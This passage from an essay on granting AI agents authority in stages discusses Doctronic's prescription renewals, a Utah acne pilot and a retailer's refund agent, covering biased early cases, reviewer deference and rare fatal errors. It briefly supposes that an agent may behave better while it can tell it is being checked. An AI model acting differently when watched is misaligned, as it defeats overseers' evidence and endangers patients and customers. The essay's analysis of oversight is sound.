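The main statistical objection to granting authority in stages is that the first cases may be unusually easy. People who sign up for a new acne app may be younger and healthier than those who come later. Doctronic's system refers complicated requests to physicians, so its record of approved renewals consists mostly of simple ones. People who want to cheat an agent also need time to learn how, so the weaknesses that outside testers found in Doctronic's system are more worrying in the later phases.

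A deployer can reduce this problem by choosing the early cases at random from all its work. The retailer could easily do this with its 20,000 requests a month, but a company with a new app has to take whatever users it gets. Such a company can instead set a separate threshold for each kind of case, as the renewal pilot reportedly does with drug classes, and go back a stage when the mix of cases changes.

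An agent might also behave better during the early stages because it can tell that someone is checking. The retailer should at least avoid mentioning the stage in the agent's instructions.

### Reviewers who tire or defer

Every later stage depends on evidence from human review, but reviewers may simply accept what the agent proposes. If physicians miss half of the serious errors, the acne pilot's bound of 0.6 per cent doubles. Reviewers are more likely to miss errors as agents improve, because it is hard to stay alert for rare mistakes. A clerk who reviews 200 refunds a day from an agent that errs once in 1,000 will see about one mistake a week.

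Draft Utah legislation from November 2026, described in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), counts a review as meaningful only if a licensed clinician has judged each patient's result before the patient receives it. The daily and weekly checks in the acne pilot would not qualify, because they happen afterwards. The definition rules out approving prescriptions in bulk, but a tired physician could still look at each one and miss an error.

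The results published from Utah in 2026 can't show whether this is happening, because an agreement rate of 96 per cent could mean that the AI is good or that clinicians deferred to it. Comparing that rate with how often physicians disagree with each other, as the state now expects, would help. If two physicians working separately chose the same cream 85 per cent of the time, but reviewers who had seen the AI's choice agreed with it 96 per cent of the time, deference would be a likely explanation.

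A deployer can also test its reviewers. The retailer might slip 20 deliberately wrong refunds into a clerk's work, with the payments blocked. If the clerk catches 12, the retailer should estimate that there are about ten real errors for every six the clerk finds. It could also ask clerks to decide some refunds before they see the agent's answer. This takes longer, but a small random sample would be enough to show whether the ordinary reviews are reliable.

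### Rare disasters

Gradual exposure provides little evidence about very rare harms. Suppose a prescribing system makes a mistake that kills one patient in 10,000. The chance of such a death among the first 600 patients would be only 6 per cent, so the system would probably pass both reviewed stages. If it then treated 100,000 people, its mistakes would kill about ten. Later sampling might not help either, because a physician who reviews one prescription in ten will usually miss the fatal one.

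Stages can still limit the damage if the number of patients grows slowly and someone investigates each death, because the first death may then come before the agent handles the next 90,000 patients. But for the worst harms, the deployer has to rely on limits on what the agent can do, such as Doctronic's exclusion of controlled drugs. The agent's record on milder risks can't justify removing those limits. Even 10,000 acne prescriptions without a complaint would be almost no evidence that the same system could safely start patients on blood thinners.
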